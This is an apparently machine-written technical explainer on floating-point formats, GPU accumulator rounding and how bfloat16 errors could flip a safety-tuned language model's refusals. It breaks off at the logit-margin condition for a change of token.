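# Does bfloat16 rounding weaken refusals in safety-tuned language models, and which layers are most sensitive?

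## The bfloat16 format and the refusals of safety-tuned models

Bfloat16 is a 16-bit number format that Google designed for neural networks. Many open language models use it for their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), their calculations, or both. A safety-tuned language model has been trained to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. Bfloat16 keeps only about three decimal digits of each number, and a single reply depends on billions of these numbers. In principle, rounding could therefore cause a model to answer a request it would have refused with more precise arithmetic. How often this happens has to be measured, and the result depends heavily on which format bfloat16 is compared with.

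### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand, which holds the digits. Its value is the significand multiplied by two to the power of the exponent. For example, the bfloat16 number closest to π is 3.140625, and its sixteen bits are 0 10000000 1001001. The leading 0 means the number is positive. The next eight bits are 128 in binary, and subtracting the format's fixed offset of 127 gives an exponent of 1. The last seven bits are the digits after the binary point. The format doesn't store the 1 before the point, because every number of normal size begins with a 1. The significand is therefore 1.1001001 in binary, or 1.5703125 in decimal, and twice that is 3.140625.

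The next bfloat16 number after 3.140625 is 3.15625. Float16, the older 16-bit format, has seven values between these two. The gaps between bfloat16 numbers widen as the numbers grow. The explainer *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic* (2020) gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive bfloat16 numbers.

The usual measure of a format's coarseness is its unit roundoff u, the largest relative error that rounding a number to the nearest available value can cause. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives u = 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p significand bits. A number z is stored as z(1 + ε), where |ε| ≤ u. This rule fails only for extremely small numbers, where the exponent can go no lower and the format starts to lose digits.

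The table compares five formats, and its significand column counts the implicit leading 1. Most of the precisions and largest values appear in Shi and in Saiki, Zorn and colleagues (2026), in *When Double Rounding is Correct*. The float16 range comes from *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing GPU arithmetic exactly.

| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Unit roundoff | Smallest normal value | Largest value |
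|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ (0.000006%) | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ (0.05%) | 0.00006 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ (0.4%) | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 4 | 2⁻⁴ (6.25%) | 0.016 | 448 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 3 | 2⁻³ (12.5%) | 0.00006 | 57,344 |

The two 8-bit formats are named for their numbers of exponent and stored significand bits. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) proposed E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values a model computes) and E5M2 for the gradients that drive training. Because E4M3 has so little range, they dropped its codes for infinity to raise the maximum from 240 to 448. Software still normally multiplies each block of numbers by a scale factor before converting it, to bring the values into the format's range.

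Four-bit formats rely on scale factors even more. As Shi describes them, each number takes one of eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6), and neighbouring numbers share a scale. MXFP4 has a power-of-two scale for each block of 32 numbers. NVFP4 has an E4M3 scale for each block of 16, plus one float32 scale for the whole matrix.

### Why Google Brain traded digits for range

Bfloat16 has the same exponent size as float32 but less than half the significand, and it has three fewer significand bits than float16. Wang and Kanwar (2019), discussing Google's chips in *BFloat16*, explain that Google chose this design because its experience with its own products showed that neural networks tolerate lost precision much better than lost range. Training produces many tiny gradients, and in float16 some of them fall below the smallest value the format can hold and become zero. Engineers who train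 in float16 avoid this with loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large constant to bring the gradients into range. Bfloat16 rarely needs loss scaling because it has the same exponent range as float32.

Bfloat16 multipliers are also smaller, which lowers hardware cost. A multiplier's area grows with the square of the significand's width, which is 8 bits in bfloat16 and 11 in float16. Wang and Kanwar put a bfloat16 multiplier at about half the size of a float16 one and an eighth of the size of a float32 one.

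Wang and Kanwar also report that bfloat16 models work as well as float32 models. This is a vendor's summary of its own experience, and it concerns accuracy over whole tasks. A model could keep its average accuracy and still change its replies to a few borderline prompts. Wang and Kanwar advise developers to run an occasional float32 baseline to check that the model behaves comparably.

A "bfloat16 model" does some of its arithmetic in float32. Google's chips multiply in bfloat16 but add the products in float32, and Shi describes the same arrangement in current GPU code, where a routine typically loads bfloat16 inputs, computes in float32 and stores a bfloat16 result. Most of the rounding therefore happens when one operation stores its result for the next. The rounding rule used at that point, usually round to nearest, determines whether the errors tend to cancel.

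### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with openly available weights that its developer describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers.

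In the standard design a layer makes two additions to the residual stream x:

x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(norm(x))

Here norm means normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before each block processes it. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector. Three weight matrices, the query, key and value projections, turn each normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key gives that earlier token's score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, giving positive weights that add up to one. The block averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, the output projection, and adds the result to the stream.

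The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Many large models replace the single MLP with a set of MLPs called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts per layer and uses six for each token. Experts contain most of these models' parameters, so developers who want to save memory start with them.

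After the last layer, a final normalisation and a matrix called the output head turn the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Other methods sample the next token using probabilities computed from the logits. Greedy decoding suits experiments on precision because exact arithmetic would give the same reply every time, so any difference must come from the numerics. But a changed token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so two replies that first differ at the third word may have little in common by the end.

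### Safety tuning and refusal

A refusal is a reply that declines to provide what the user asked for. Models that have only been pretrained continue text and do not reliably refuse, so developers train them to do so in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on sample conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that concerns harmful requests.

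A standard transformer produces refusals with the same matrices and logits as any other text, so rounding can affect a refusal in the same way that it affects a spelling or a choice of synonym. This is true even though the activations of refused and answered prompts tend to separate along one direction, called the refusal direction.

Researchers need a rule for recognising refusals before they can count them. The cheapest method is to search the beginning of each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". This wrongly counts replies that open with sympathy and then comply, such as "I'm sorry you are dealing with this. Here are the steps". Classifier models, often language models instructed to judge replies, process the whole reply and catch that case. However, they can mislabel a refusal as compliance if it repeats the dangerous request at length. Human reviewers handle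 both cases well, but two careful reviewers may disagree about a partial answer, which gives a general outline and leaves out the operative detail. Their time is also expensive, which keeps the samples small.

Scoring errors matter more in precision experiments than elsewhere. A small change in arithmetic can alter the wording of a refusal without altering the decision. If the float32 reply begins "I can't help with that" and the bfloat16 reply begins "That is not something to assist with", scoring with a phrase list that contains only the first wording would wrongly count a change from refusal to compliance. When the true effect is around one prompt in a hundred, a few such errors could produce an apparent effect just as large. A classifier is itself a neural network with rounding errors, so it should run in one fixed format for both sets of replies.

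### What would count as weakening

An experiment needs a reference precision, the format against which changes are measured. If the weights, prompts and decoding method are fixed, a refusal flip is a prompt that the model refuses in one format and answers in the other. Flips can go in either direction. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts in float32. In bfloat16, it answers nine of those 900 but refuses nine of the 100 it answered before. The refusal rate is 90% in both formats, even though there were 18 flips.

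Rounding weakens refusals on average only if more prompts flip from refusal to answer than from answer to refusal. A developer might also care about the conditional flip rate, which is the share of prompts refused at the reference precision that the model answers at the lower one. Here it is nine in 900, or 1%, and each of those nine replies may contain something harmful. Similarly, the most sensitive parts of the model are those that produce the most flips from refusal to answer when they alone run at lower precision.

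Three comparisons tend to run together in discussions of "low precision", and evidence from one does not carry over to another.

Running a model with the same bfloat16 weights in both bfloat16 and float32 isolates the effect of the arithmetic. Saiki and colleagues prove that a simple test shows whether one format contains every value of another. Float32 passes this test for bfloat16 because it has more digits of precision, a smaller minimum step between values, and a larger maximum. Loading bfloat16 weights into float32 therefore changes none of them, and only the intermediate results differ.

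Neither bfloat16 nor float16 can represent every value of the other. Weights of ordinary size still convert from bfloat16 to float16 without loss, because float16 has three more binary digits of precision. Float16 starts to lose digits at magnitudes below about 0.000008 and overflows above 65,504, though overflow is more of a danger for activations than for weights. Outside these ranges, comparing the two formats mostly shows the effect of making rounding errors in activations one eighth as large.

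Quantising a model from bfloat16 to 8 or 4 bits usually changes the weights themselves. The unit roundoff of the 8-bit format E4M3 is 16 times that of bfloat16, and that of the 4-bit element is 64 times, before any scale factors are applied. The outcome also depends on how the engineer chose the scales. If a model loses refusals at 4 bits, that is therefore very weak evidence that it loses any in bfloat16.

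The word "erosion" is also a problem because it implies that refusals were once firmer. If the safety tuning ran in bfloat16, there may never have been a version with firmer refusals. Training software commonly keeps a float32 master copy of the weights for the optimiser, the program that updates them, but computes the model's replies with a rounded copy. A model trained this way learned to refuse with the rounding in place, so running it in float32 departs from the conditions of training. There is no obvious reason for that change to make refusals more frequent.

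### Formats of open-weight models in 2026

Until recently, open models were normally tuned in bfloat16, but several of the largest releases of 2026 were not. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company trained its 2.8-trillion-parameter model with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations from the SFT stage onward. NVIDIA (2026) lists the same formats for the version it serves. An earlier Moonshot AI model, presented in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, already had 4-bit integer weights.

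The method is quantisation-aware training. During each forward pass, the software rounds the weights to 4 bits, so the model computes its output with the rounded values. During the backward pass, it ignores the rounding and applies the updates to a higher-precision copy of the weights. *InfiX-V1* (November 2026) gives two reasons for training this way: quantising a model only at deployment may degrade it, and RL works better when the trainer and the engine that generates the replies assign similar probabilities to the same text. In that model, only the routed experts have 4-bit weights. All activations and other modules stay in bfloat16.

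DeepSeek-V4's post-training works in much the same way. The optimiser keeps float32 master weights, and the expert weights are rounded to MXFP4 before the computation runs in FP8. The model generates sample replies for RL with the actual 4-bit weights, so that its behaviour matches the deployed service. The model therefore learned any refusals from this stage with 4-bit experts.

The same report includes a small direct measurement of the effect of bfloat16 rounding. For long texts, DeepSeek-V4 computes index scores to select which stored entries of the earlier text its attention will read. When DeepSeek's engineers rounded these scores from float32 to bfloat16, the selection step ran twice as fast and still recovered 99.7% of the entries. About three in a thousand were missed, so a rounding error of under half a percent occasionally changed a yes-or-no choice inside the model. This result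 concerns retrieval and is not direct evidence about refusals.

Other developers publish 8-bit weights. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* offers the instruction-tuned model in FP8, with a bfloat16 version also available. vLLM's deployment guide, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, says the later Mistral Small 4 has weights in E4M3, except for the output head and the image-processing parts, which remain in bfloat16. The release format alone does not show which precision was used for tuning.

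Developers still release models in bfloat16. In June, NVIDIA (2026) released its 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra in bfloat16, with a separate NVFP4 version for smaller installations. Bfloat16 is also common among small models. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA-Accelerated Mistral 3 Open Models Deliver Efficiency, Accuracy at Any Scale* lists bfloat16 versions of the Ministral 3 models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their instruction-tuned variants also come in FP8 and a 4-bit format.

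The right reference precision therefore differs from model to model. If a small model was tuned and released in bfloat16, its 8-bit and 4-bit copies should be compared with that release, and any refusals they lose are losses relative to the developer's own version. For Kimi K3, the reference is the MXFP4 version, and a bfloat16 copy is the conversion. An MXFP4 weight has two significant binary digits and a power-of-two scale, so the bfloat16 copy holds exactly the same weight values in four times the space. Running this copy gives the activations more precision than they had in training, but it cannot restore firmer refusals from a 16-bit original, because the tuning never produced one.

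## How bfloat16 arithmetic rounds, and when its errors are systematic

A bfloat16 number has the same layout as the first half of a float32 number, so the quickest way to convert a float32 value is to delete its last sixteen bits. This is called truncation, and software used it when bfloat16 was new and served mainly as a storage format. Most current hardware and software round to the nearest bfloat16 value instead, although many people still assume that bfloat16 arithmetic always truncates.

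Truncation always moves a number toward zero, so its errors share a direction and add up over a long calculation. Rounding to nearest usually moves about as many numbers up as down, and most of the errors cancel.

### Converting float32 to bfloat16

In binary, 1.013671875 is 1.000000111, which has nine digits after the point. Bfloat16 stores only seven. Truncation deletes the last two and leaves 1.0000001, or 1.0078125. Rounding to nearest gives 1.0000010, or 1.015625, because the last two digits are worth three quarters of the step between neighbouring bfloat16 values. The relative error is 0.58% with truncation and 0.19% with rounding.

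*Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores* (2022) describes the general rule, called round to nearest even. If the first deleted bit is 0, the number rounds down. If it is 1 and any later deleted bit is also 1, the number rounds up. If it is 1 and the rest are 0, the number is exactly halfway between two neighbours and rounds to the one whose last bit is 0. For example, 1.00390625 is halfway between 1 and 1.0078125 and becomes 1, while 1.01171875 is halfway between 1.0078125 and 1.015625 and becomes 1.015625. Always rounding ties up would create a small drift.

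According to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*, conversion to bfloat16 on the company's TPUs (tensor processing units, its chips for neural networks) rounds to nearest even. NVIDIA's *Bfloat16 Precision Conversion and Data Movement* gives the same rule for the default conversion functions on its GPUs, where truncation requires a separate function. Intel also documents nearest-even conversion in its compiler. Most people who convert a whole model use PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, which casts every parameter with rounding to nearest even, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.bfloat16 < how does it work? in bf 16 model*.

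AMD's library of kernels (GPU routines) is a possible exception. Its *bfloat16.hpp Source File* contains both nearest-even and truncating conversions, and a build setting selects the default. Nearest-even rounding takes little extra work. The conversion treats the float32 number as a 32-bit integer, adds 32,767, adds 1 more if the last bit to be kept is 1, and then deletes the lower sixteen bits. For 1.013671875, the lower sixteen bits equal 49,152 and the last kept bit is 1, so the conversion adds 32,768. The total of 81,920 exceeds 65,535, so a 1 carries into the kept bits. The truncating version skips the addition. If a kernel built with this library behaves oddly, it is worth checking which version it uses.

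*BFloat16 processing for Neural Networks on Armv8-A* (2019), by the Arm engineer Stephens, describes two rounding rules in Arm's processors. The instruction that converts float32 to bfloat16 follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, which rounds to nearest even by default. The original dot-product and matrix instructions use round to odd, which sends any inexact result to the neighbour whose last bit is 1. The error can approach a full step, twice the maximum for rounding to nearest, but the odd neighbour is above the exact value about as often as below it, so round to odd has no general bias. These instructions apply it to the float32 sums inside the calculation, where a step is very small. Stephens reports that round to odd and other simplifications reduced the area of the dot-product circuit to 65% or less of that of a fully compliant one.

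### A matrix multiplication step by step

Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a dot product. The hardware multiplies the entries of a row by the matching entries of a column and adds the products. With bfloat16 inputs, the multiplications cause no rounding error in ordinary cases, because the product of two 8-bit significands has at most 16 bits and float32 can hold 24. For example, 1.0078125 squared is 1.00000100000001 in binary, which has 15 significant bits. Bfloat16 would round this to 1.015625, but the hardware uses the exact product in the addition.

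The matrix multiplication routine adds the products in an accumulator, a register that holds the running total at roughly float32 precision. It rounds each output to bfloat16 only once, when it stores the finished sum, even if that output combines several thousand products.

Keeping the running total in bfloat16 would be far worse than keeping it in float32. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258. Ties round to the value whose significand ends in 0, which here is 256. If a thousand ones are added one at a time to a bfloat16 total that starts at zero, the total therefore stops growing at 256. A float32 total reaches 1,000, which bfloat16 can represent exactly. Adding ones to a float32 total fails in the same way, but only once the total reaches 16,777,216.

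### What tests of GPU accumulators found

GPU makers seldom document how their accumulators round, so researchers have inferred it by testing carefully chosen inputs. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that Fasi and colleagues earlier concluded that NVIDIA's tensor cores (the matrix units in its GPUs) truncate their results. Its own tests show that the cores do discard digits but don't follow the standard rule for rounding toward zero.

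A tensor core adds a block of products at once. It first finds the largest exponent in the block and shifts the other numbers to match, like lining up decimal points before adding on paper. Digits shifted past the end of the register are lost. The core then adds what remains and truncates the total to float32.

Discarding digits before the addition can produce errors that truncating the finished sum could not. If a block contains 1 and a negative product so small that the shift removes it entirely, the computed total is 1, which is slightly above the true sum. Correct rounding toward zero would never give a positive result larger than the true sum. Several small products can also disappear separately even though their sum is large enough to change the result. On an A100, seven positive products just under 2⁻²⁴ would all vanish beside a 1, although they add up to about three and a half steps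 in float32.

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) made the most complete measurements, in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. They built software models of the tensor cores in eleven NVIDIA GPUs and compared them with the hardware on up to ten million random inputs, revising a model whenever the two disagreed. Their models agree with the three stages that *Hawkeye* recovers for float16 on the A100's generation: multiplication at expanded precision, addition in groups with truncation at alignment, and a final conversion. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) extended the method to AMD's GPUs in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*. The table gives both studies' results for bfloat16 inputs and float32 outputs.

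| GPU | Products per block | Addition within the block | Rounding to float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | Keeps 24 binary digits after the point | Truncation |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | Keeps 25 binary digits after the point | Truncation |
| AMD MI100 | 2 | Exact | Nearest even |
| AMD MI250 | 2 or 4, depending on the instruction | Adds in pairs, rounding after each addition | Nearest even |
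| AMD MI300X | 8 | Keeps 24 binary digits, then adds the running total with some rounding down | Nearest even |

Two GPUs from the same company can thus give different answers to the same small multiplication. The factors behind a product can also affect the result. On the A100, computing 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5 preserves one more digit of the other terms in the sum than computing it as 2.25 × 1, and Khattak and Mikaitis found a case where this changes the sum.

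The MI300X has its own small bias because it rounds some intermediate values toward minus infinity rather than toward zero. Khattak and colleagues added 1 and a number slightly larger than 2⁻²⁴ and got exactly 1. With both signs reversed, they got −(1 + 2⁻²³), so the negative total was slightly larger in magnitude than the positive one.

These effects are much smaller than the error from the final rounding to bfloat16. Truncating a total to float32 loses less than 2⁻²³ of its value, while rounding it to bfloat16 can change it by up to 2⁻⁸, which is 32,768 times as much. Most accumulator errors disappear in the final rounding, because a tiny change in the total alters the result only if it moves the total across the midpoint between two bfloat16 values. When Stephens replaced round to nearest even with round to odd in the accumulation of simulated large matrix multiplications, between 0.04%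 and 0.14% of the final bfloat16 results changed. More than 90% of those changes affected only the last digit.

Khattak and Mikaitis found that the native 8-bit (FP8) units of the H100 keep only 13 binary digits after the point when they align products, compared with 25 for bfloat16. The digits they discard can be 4,096 times as large as those lost with bfloat16. An experiment that compares bfloat16 with FP8 on an H100 may therefore change the precision of both the inputs and the accumulator. On the newer B200, the FP8 units keep 25 digits.

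### How errors grow with the length of a sum

Numerical analysts have two standard estimates for the error of a long sum. The worst-case estimate assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and that all of them point the same way. If a computer adds n terms x₁ to xₙ one after another, with unit roundoff u, the computed sum ŝ and the exact sum s satisfy approximately

|ŝ − s| ≤ n u (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

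as long as nu is much less than 1. The probabilistic estimate treats the errors as independent and centred on zero. Errors of this kind partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and n gives way to its square root:

|ŝ − s| ≤ λ √n u (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Here λ is a modest constant, and a larger λ makes the bound more likely to hold. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) applies both approaches to tensor cores, with one unit roundoff for the inputs and a smaller one for the accumulator.

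For a vector of 7,168 numbers, the width of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a float32 accumulator that rounds to nearest has a worst-case term nu of about 0.04% and a √n u of about 0.0005%. Both are well below the 0.4% unit roundoff of the final conversion to bfloat16, and nu would reach 0.4% only at about 65,000 products. In a bfloat16 accumulator, nu would be 2,800%, which makes the worst-case bound useless, and √n u would be 33%.

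Tensor cores truncate, which makes the assumption that rounding errors are independent harder to defend, so a worst-case bound is safer. An H100 that ran all 7,168 products through one accumulator would process 448 blocks of sixteen. In each block, converting to float32 loses less than 2⁻²³ of the total, and aligning the smaller terms loses less than four times that amount. Over all the blocks, the loss stays below 0.03% of the summed magnitudes, about one fifteenth of bfloat16's unit roundoff.

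The accumulator's error depends on the size of the products, while the final rounding error depends on the size of the result. When large positive and negative products nearly cancel, the result may be much smaller than the products, and the accumulator's share of the relative error grows. The worst case is unlikely here, however, because truncation rounds positive terms down and negative terms up, so these errors also tend to cancel.

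### The bias of truncation

If a program truncates when it converts a number to bfloat16, it deletes the digits that don't fit. The number can be written as m times a power of two, where the significand m lies between 1 and 2. Neighbouring bfloat16 significands are 2⁻⁷ apart. If the deleted digits are effectively random, truncation lowers the significand by half that gap on average, or 2⁻⁸, so the average relative loss is 2⁻⁸/m.

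The last step is to average over m. Numbers that spread over several powers of two tend to have log-uniform significands, with density 1/(m ln 2), which favours values near 1. Averaging 2⁻⁸/m with this density gives

2⁻⁸ × ∫₁² 1/(m² ln 2) dm = 2⁻⁸ / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.0028

Truncation therefore shrinks each number by about 0.28% on average. The exact distribution hardly matters, since evenly spread significands would give 0.27%.

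In a dot product, each term loses its own fraction δᵢ. The computed sum separates into a common shrinkage and a remainder, where δ̄ is the average loss:

Σ aᵢbᵢ(1 − δᵢ) = (1 − δ̄) Σ aᵢbᵢ − Σ (δᵢ − δ̄) aᵢbᵢ

Truncating only one input to each product causes a uniform shrinkage of 0.28%, plus an error that behaves like ordinary random error. This second error has a standard deviation of about 0.18%, nearly the same as the 0.17% for rounding to nearest. Truncating both inputs increases the uniform shrinkage to about 0.56%.

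A transformer can tolerate some of this error. If every entry of a vector shrinks by the same factor, normalisation almost completely reverses the change. Greedy decoding is unaffected, because multiplying all the logits by 0.997 leaves the highest one highest. When a program samples from the probabilities instead, the shrinkage acts like a slightly higher temperature setting, which makes less likely tokens more likely. If one logit led another by 10, the gap would shrink by 0.028 and the odds in favour of the leading token would fall by almost 3%.

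The shrinkage does not fully cancel in the residual stream, because the stream adds vectors that have shrunk by different amounts. If a block's output a loses a fraction δ before it joins the stream x, the new stream is x + a − δa. Normalisation can correct this vector's length but not the relative sizes of x and a, so its direction changes unless a is parallel to x + a.

The imbalance grows if the program also truncates the stream every time it stores it. A 61-layer model of the standard design stores the stream 122 times, so the first block's contribution is truncated 122 times and the last block's only once. If each truncation removes 0.28%, the first contribution ends up about 29% smaller relative to the last. The final normalisation doesn't correct this, because it rescales both by the same factor. Rounding to nearest over the same 122 steps would leave a random error of about 1.8% in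 a typical entry. These rough estimates treat the deleted digits as random at every step, but they show why a bias too small to notice in one operation could matter over a whole model.

Softmax is also sensitive to scale. Multiplying every attention score by the same factor changes the attention weights, whereas adding a constant does not, because the constant cancels when softmax divides by the total. If truncation shrinks queries and keys by 0.28% each, their dot products shrink by about 0.56%. A token whose score leads another's by 10 would then lead by 9.944, and the ratio of their weights would fall by about 5.5%, making attention slightly more even. Many MLPs also use nonlinear functions whose output doesn't scale in proportion to their input, so shrinking the input changes the pattern of the output as well as its size.

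These shrinkage estimates do not apply to a model whose conversions round to nearest even. They are a reason to check a kernel's rounding mode before attributing its behaviour to bfloat16 itself.

### When rounding to nearest is biased

Rounding to nearest has no bias when the deleted digits are random, but in a trained network they sometimes aren't. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) investigates the clearest example, a failure that had puzzled developers for more than two years. When people trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in bfloat16 with flash attention, the loss could suddenly explode after several thousand steps. Flash attention is a widely used method that computes attention block by block to avoid storing the full table of scores.

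Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure in a 12-layer model, then changed one part of the calculation at a time, replaying the same batches of data in every run. Switching off block-by-block processing made no difference. Replacing flash attention with ordinary attention in the second layer alone prevented the failure. So did computing the attention output in float32 for six of the heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) while keeping everything else in bfloat16. They traced the error to the product of the attention weights and the values.

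The cause is a standard step that keeps the exponentials in softmax from overflowing. The program first subtracts the largest score in each row, so that score becomes 0 and its exponential is exactly 1. If two earlier tokens tie for the largest score, both have a weight of exactly 1 before normalisation, and the program adds their two bfloat16 values unchanged.

When those values have the same sign and exponent, their sum needs nine binary digits, one more than bfloat16 has. Dropping the ninth digit loses nothing if it is 0, but if it is 1, the sum lies exactly halfway between two bfloat16 numbers. With nothing else in the sum, the nearest-even rule would round about half of these ties up and half down. But the other tokens in the row also contribute small amounts. In the case Qiu and Yao examined, the values in the affected dimension were mostly negative, so these contributions usually pushed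 the sum slightly past the halfway point, away from zero. Almost all of these sums therefore rounded in the same direction.

In the worked example, the float32 sum is about −4.70399, which lies between the bfloat16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875. Their midpoint is −4.703125. The sum is less than 0.001 beyond it, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of almost half a step. If the ninth digit is a 1 about half the time, the error averages roughly a quarter of a step in the direction away from zero, or between 0.1% and 0.2% of the value. This is half the size of the truncation bias, and it occurs even though the hardware follows the nearest-even rule correctly.

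In training, this bias entered the gradient of the query weights. The gradient errors had very similar patterns across tokens and training steps, so they accumulated, and the weights grew until training failed. To test this explanation, Qiu and Yao changed how much the program subtracts from a row when its maximum is repeated, so that the largest weights before normalisation fall below 1. In exact arithmetic this leaves the attention output the same, because subtracting any constant from a row cancels in softmax. With the change, the small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without failing. Subtracting a small fixed constant was not enough, because it introduced its own systematic rounding error.

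The intervention targets the proposed cause and removes the effect, which is strong evidence about this one failure. Qiu and Yao saw consistent results on two NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei chip, but they caution that the finding may not extend to other architectures or larger models. The failure also occurred during training, where a bias can build up in the model's weights over thousands of steps. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so the bias can only shift the attention outputs for the reply it is producing. The conditions for the bias may still recur, since Qiu and Yao identify attention sinks, tokens that attract very high scores from many positions, as a likely source of attention weights equal to 1.

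### Why the order of addition matters

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on its order. With bfloat16 totals and the numbers 256, 1 and 1, the result can be either 256 or 258:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Float32 accumulators behave the same way at a finer scale. Khattak and colleagues added 1, 2⁻²³ and 2⁻²⁴ on an AMD MI100 with float32 inputs. The result was 1 + 2⁻²³ or 1 + 2⁻²², depending on which number came last. The exact sum is midway between these, so neither order is more accurate. The researchers used such differences to work out the order in which the hardware adds.

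Users rarely choose the order of summation. It depends on the GPU's block size and on how the software divides a long sum among parallel processors. Unless the server uses batch-invariant kernels, that division can change with the shape of the matrices, and so with the number of requests handled together. Two runs of the same bfloat16 model on the same prompt can therefore differ even though both follow the same rounding rules.

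Stephens also found that reversing the order of addition, with rounding to nearest even throughout, changed 0.02% to 0.08% of the final bfloat16 results. When he did the same in one speech-recognition network and two image classifiers, their scores changed by at most about 0.00002. Like Google's accuracy reports, these averages provide little evidence about borderline decisions.

At the rates Stephens found, reversing the order in a single matrix multiplication would change between one and six entries in a vector of 7,168 numbers. Most of those entries would move by one bfloat16 step, which is between 0.4% and 0.8% of their value. The next layer would start from the altered vector.

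## How a rounding error can change a refusal

A rounding error in a layer's input slightly changes its output, and the difference passes to every later layer. Usually the model still produces the same token. A refusal changes only if the accumulated error reorders the logits at a step where the next token determines whether the model declines or answers.

### From one layer to the logits

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared TinyLlama's residual streams in bfloat16 and float16, layer by layer, on problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions. TinyLlama is a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, 22 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Most of the difference between the two streams comes from bfloat16, the coarser format.

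At the first layer, the two vectors differed by 0.39% of their length, about one unit roundoff. By the last layer, the difference was more than 400 times longer, but the vectors had also grown much longer, so the relative difference stayed below 1.3% throughout. It roughly tripled over 22 layers, less than the 4.7-fold growth of a random walk with one equal step per layer. The errors in this model therefore show no obvious tendency to accumulate in one direction.

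The output head then turned a difference of 0.92 between the final vectors into one of 4.63 between the two sets of logits. Du and colleagues describe this as a fivefold amplification, but most of the increase comes from the number of entries rising from 2,048 to 32,000. The typical difference per entry grew only from 0.020 to 0.026, and the total difference fell from about 1% of the vector's length to 0.5%. A typical TinyLlama logit thus moves by about 0.026 when the format changes. If two logits move independently, the gap between them moves by about √2 times as much, or 0.037.

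Rounding errors also carry over from one token to the next. To save computation, a model stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache and reuses them at every later step, along with their rounding errors. TinyLlama's bfloat16 and float16 replies differed on 59 of 100 maths problems. For each of these, Du and colleagues recomputed the step where the two replies split, using only the text, not the cached values. The two formats disagreed again in 34 cases and agreed in the other 25, so those 25 splits had depended on errors carried forward in the cache.

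### Near-ties between logits

Bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next, and float16 has 1,024. Logits between 16 and 32 are therefore rounded to steps of 0.125 in bfloat16 and 0.0156 in float16. Between 8 and 16, both steps are half as large.

Suppose the exact logits are 20.05 for "Sorry" and 20.01 for "Sure". Float16 stores them as 20.047 and 20.016, which preserves their order, but bfloat16 stores both as 20. The program must then break the tie with a fixed rule unrelated to the request, such as choosing the token with the lower number in the vocabulary.

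This last rounding can make two logits equal, but it cannot reverse their order, because rounding never makes the larger of two numbers the smaller. A reversal requires an error earlier in the model. If the exact logits are 20.07 and 20.05, bfloat16 stores them as 20.125 and 20, because they lie on either side of the midpoint 20.0625. If an earlier error lowers the first by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, bfloat16 instead stores 20 and 20.125, which gives the other token a lead of 0.125.

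Du and colleagues state the exact condition for a change of token. Let z(a) be the logit of the leading token a in one format, z(b) the logit of a rival b, and Δz the change in each logit when the format changes. Leaving exact ties aside, the model picks a different token if and only if some rival satisfies

Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b)

The right-hand side is how far the rival's logit is below the highest logit. For the runner-up, this gap is the logit margin. Only the relative change between the two tokens' logits matters, so an error that raises every logit by the same amount does not affect which token is chosen.

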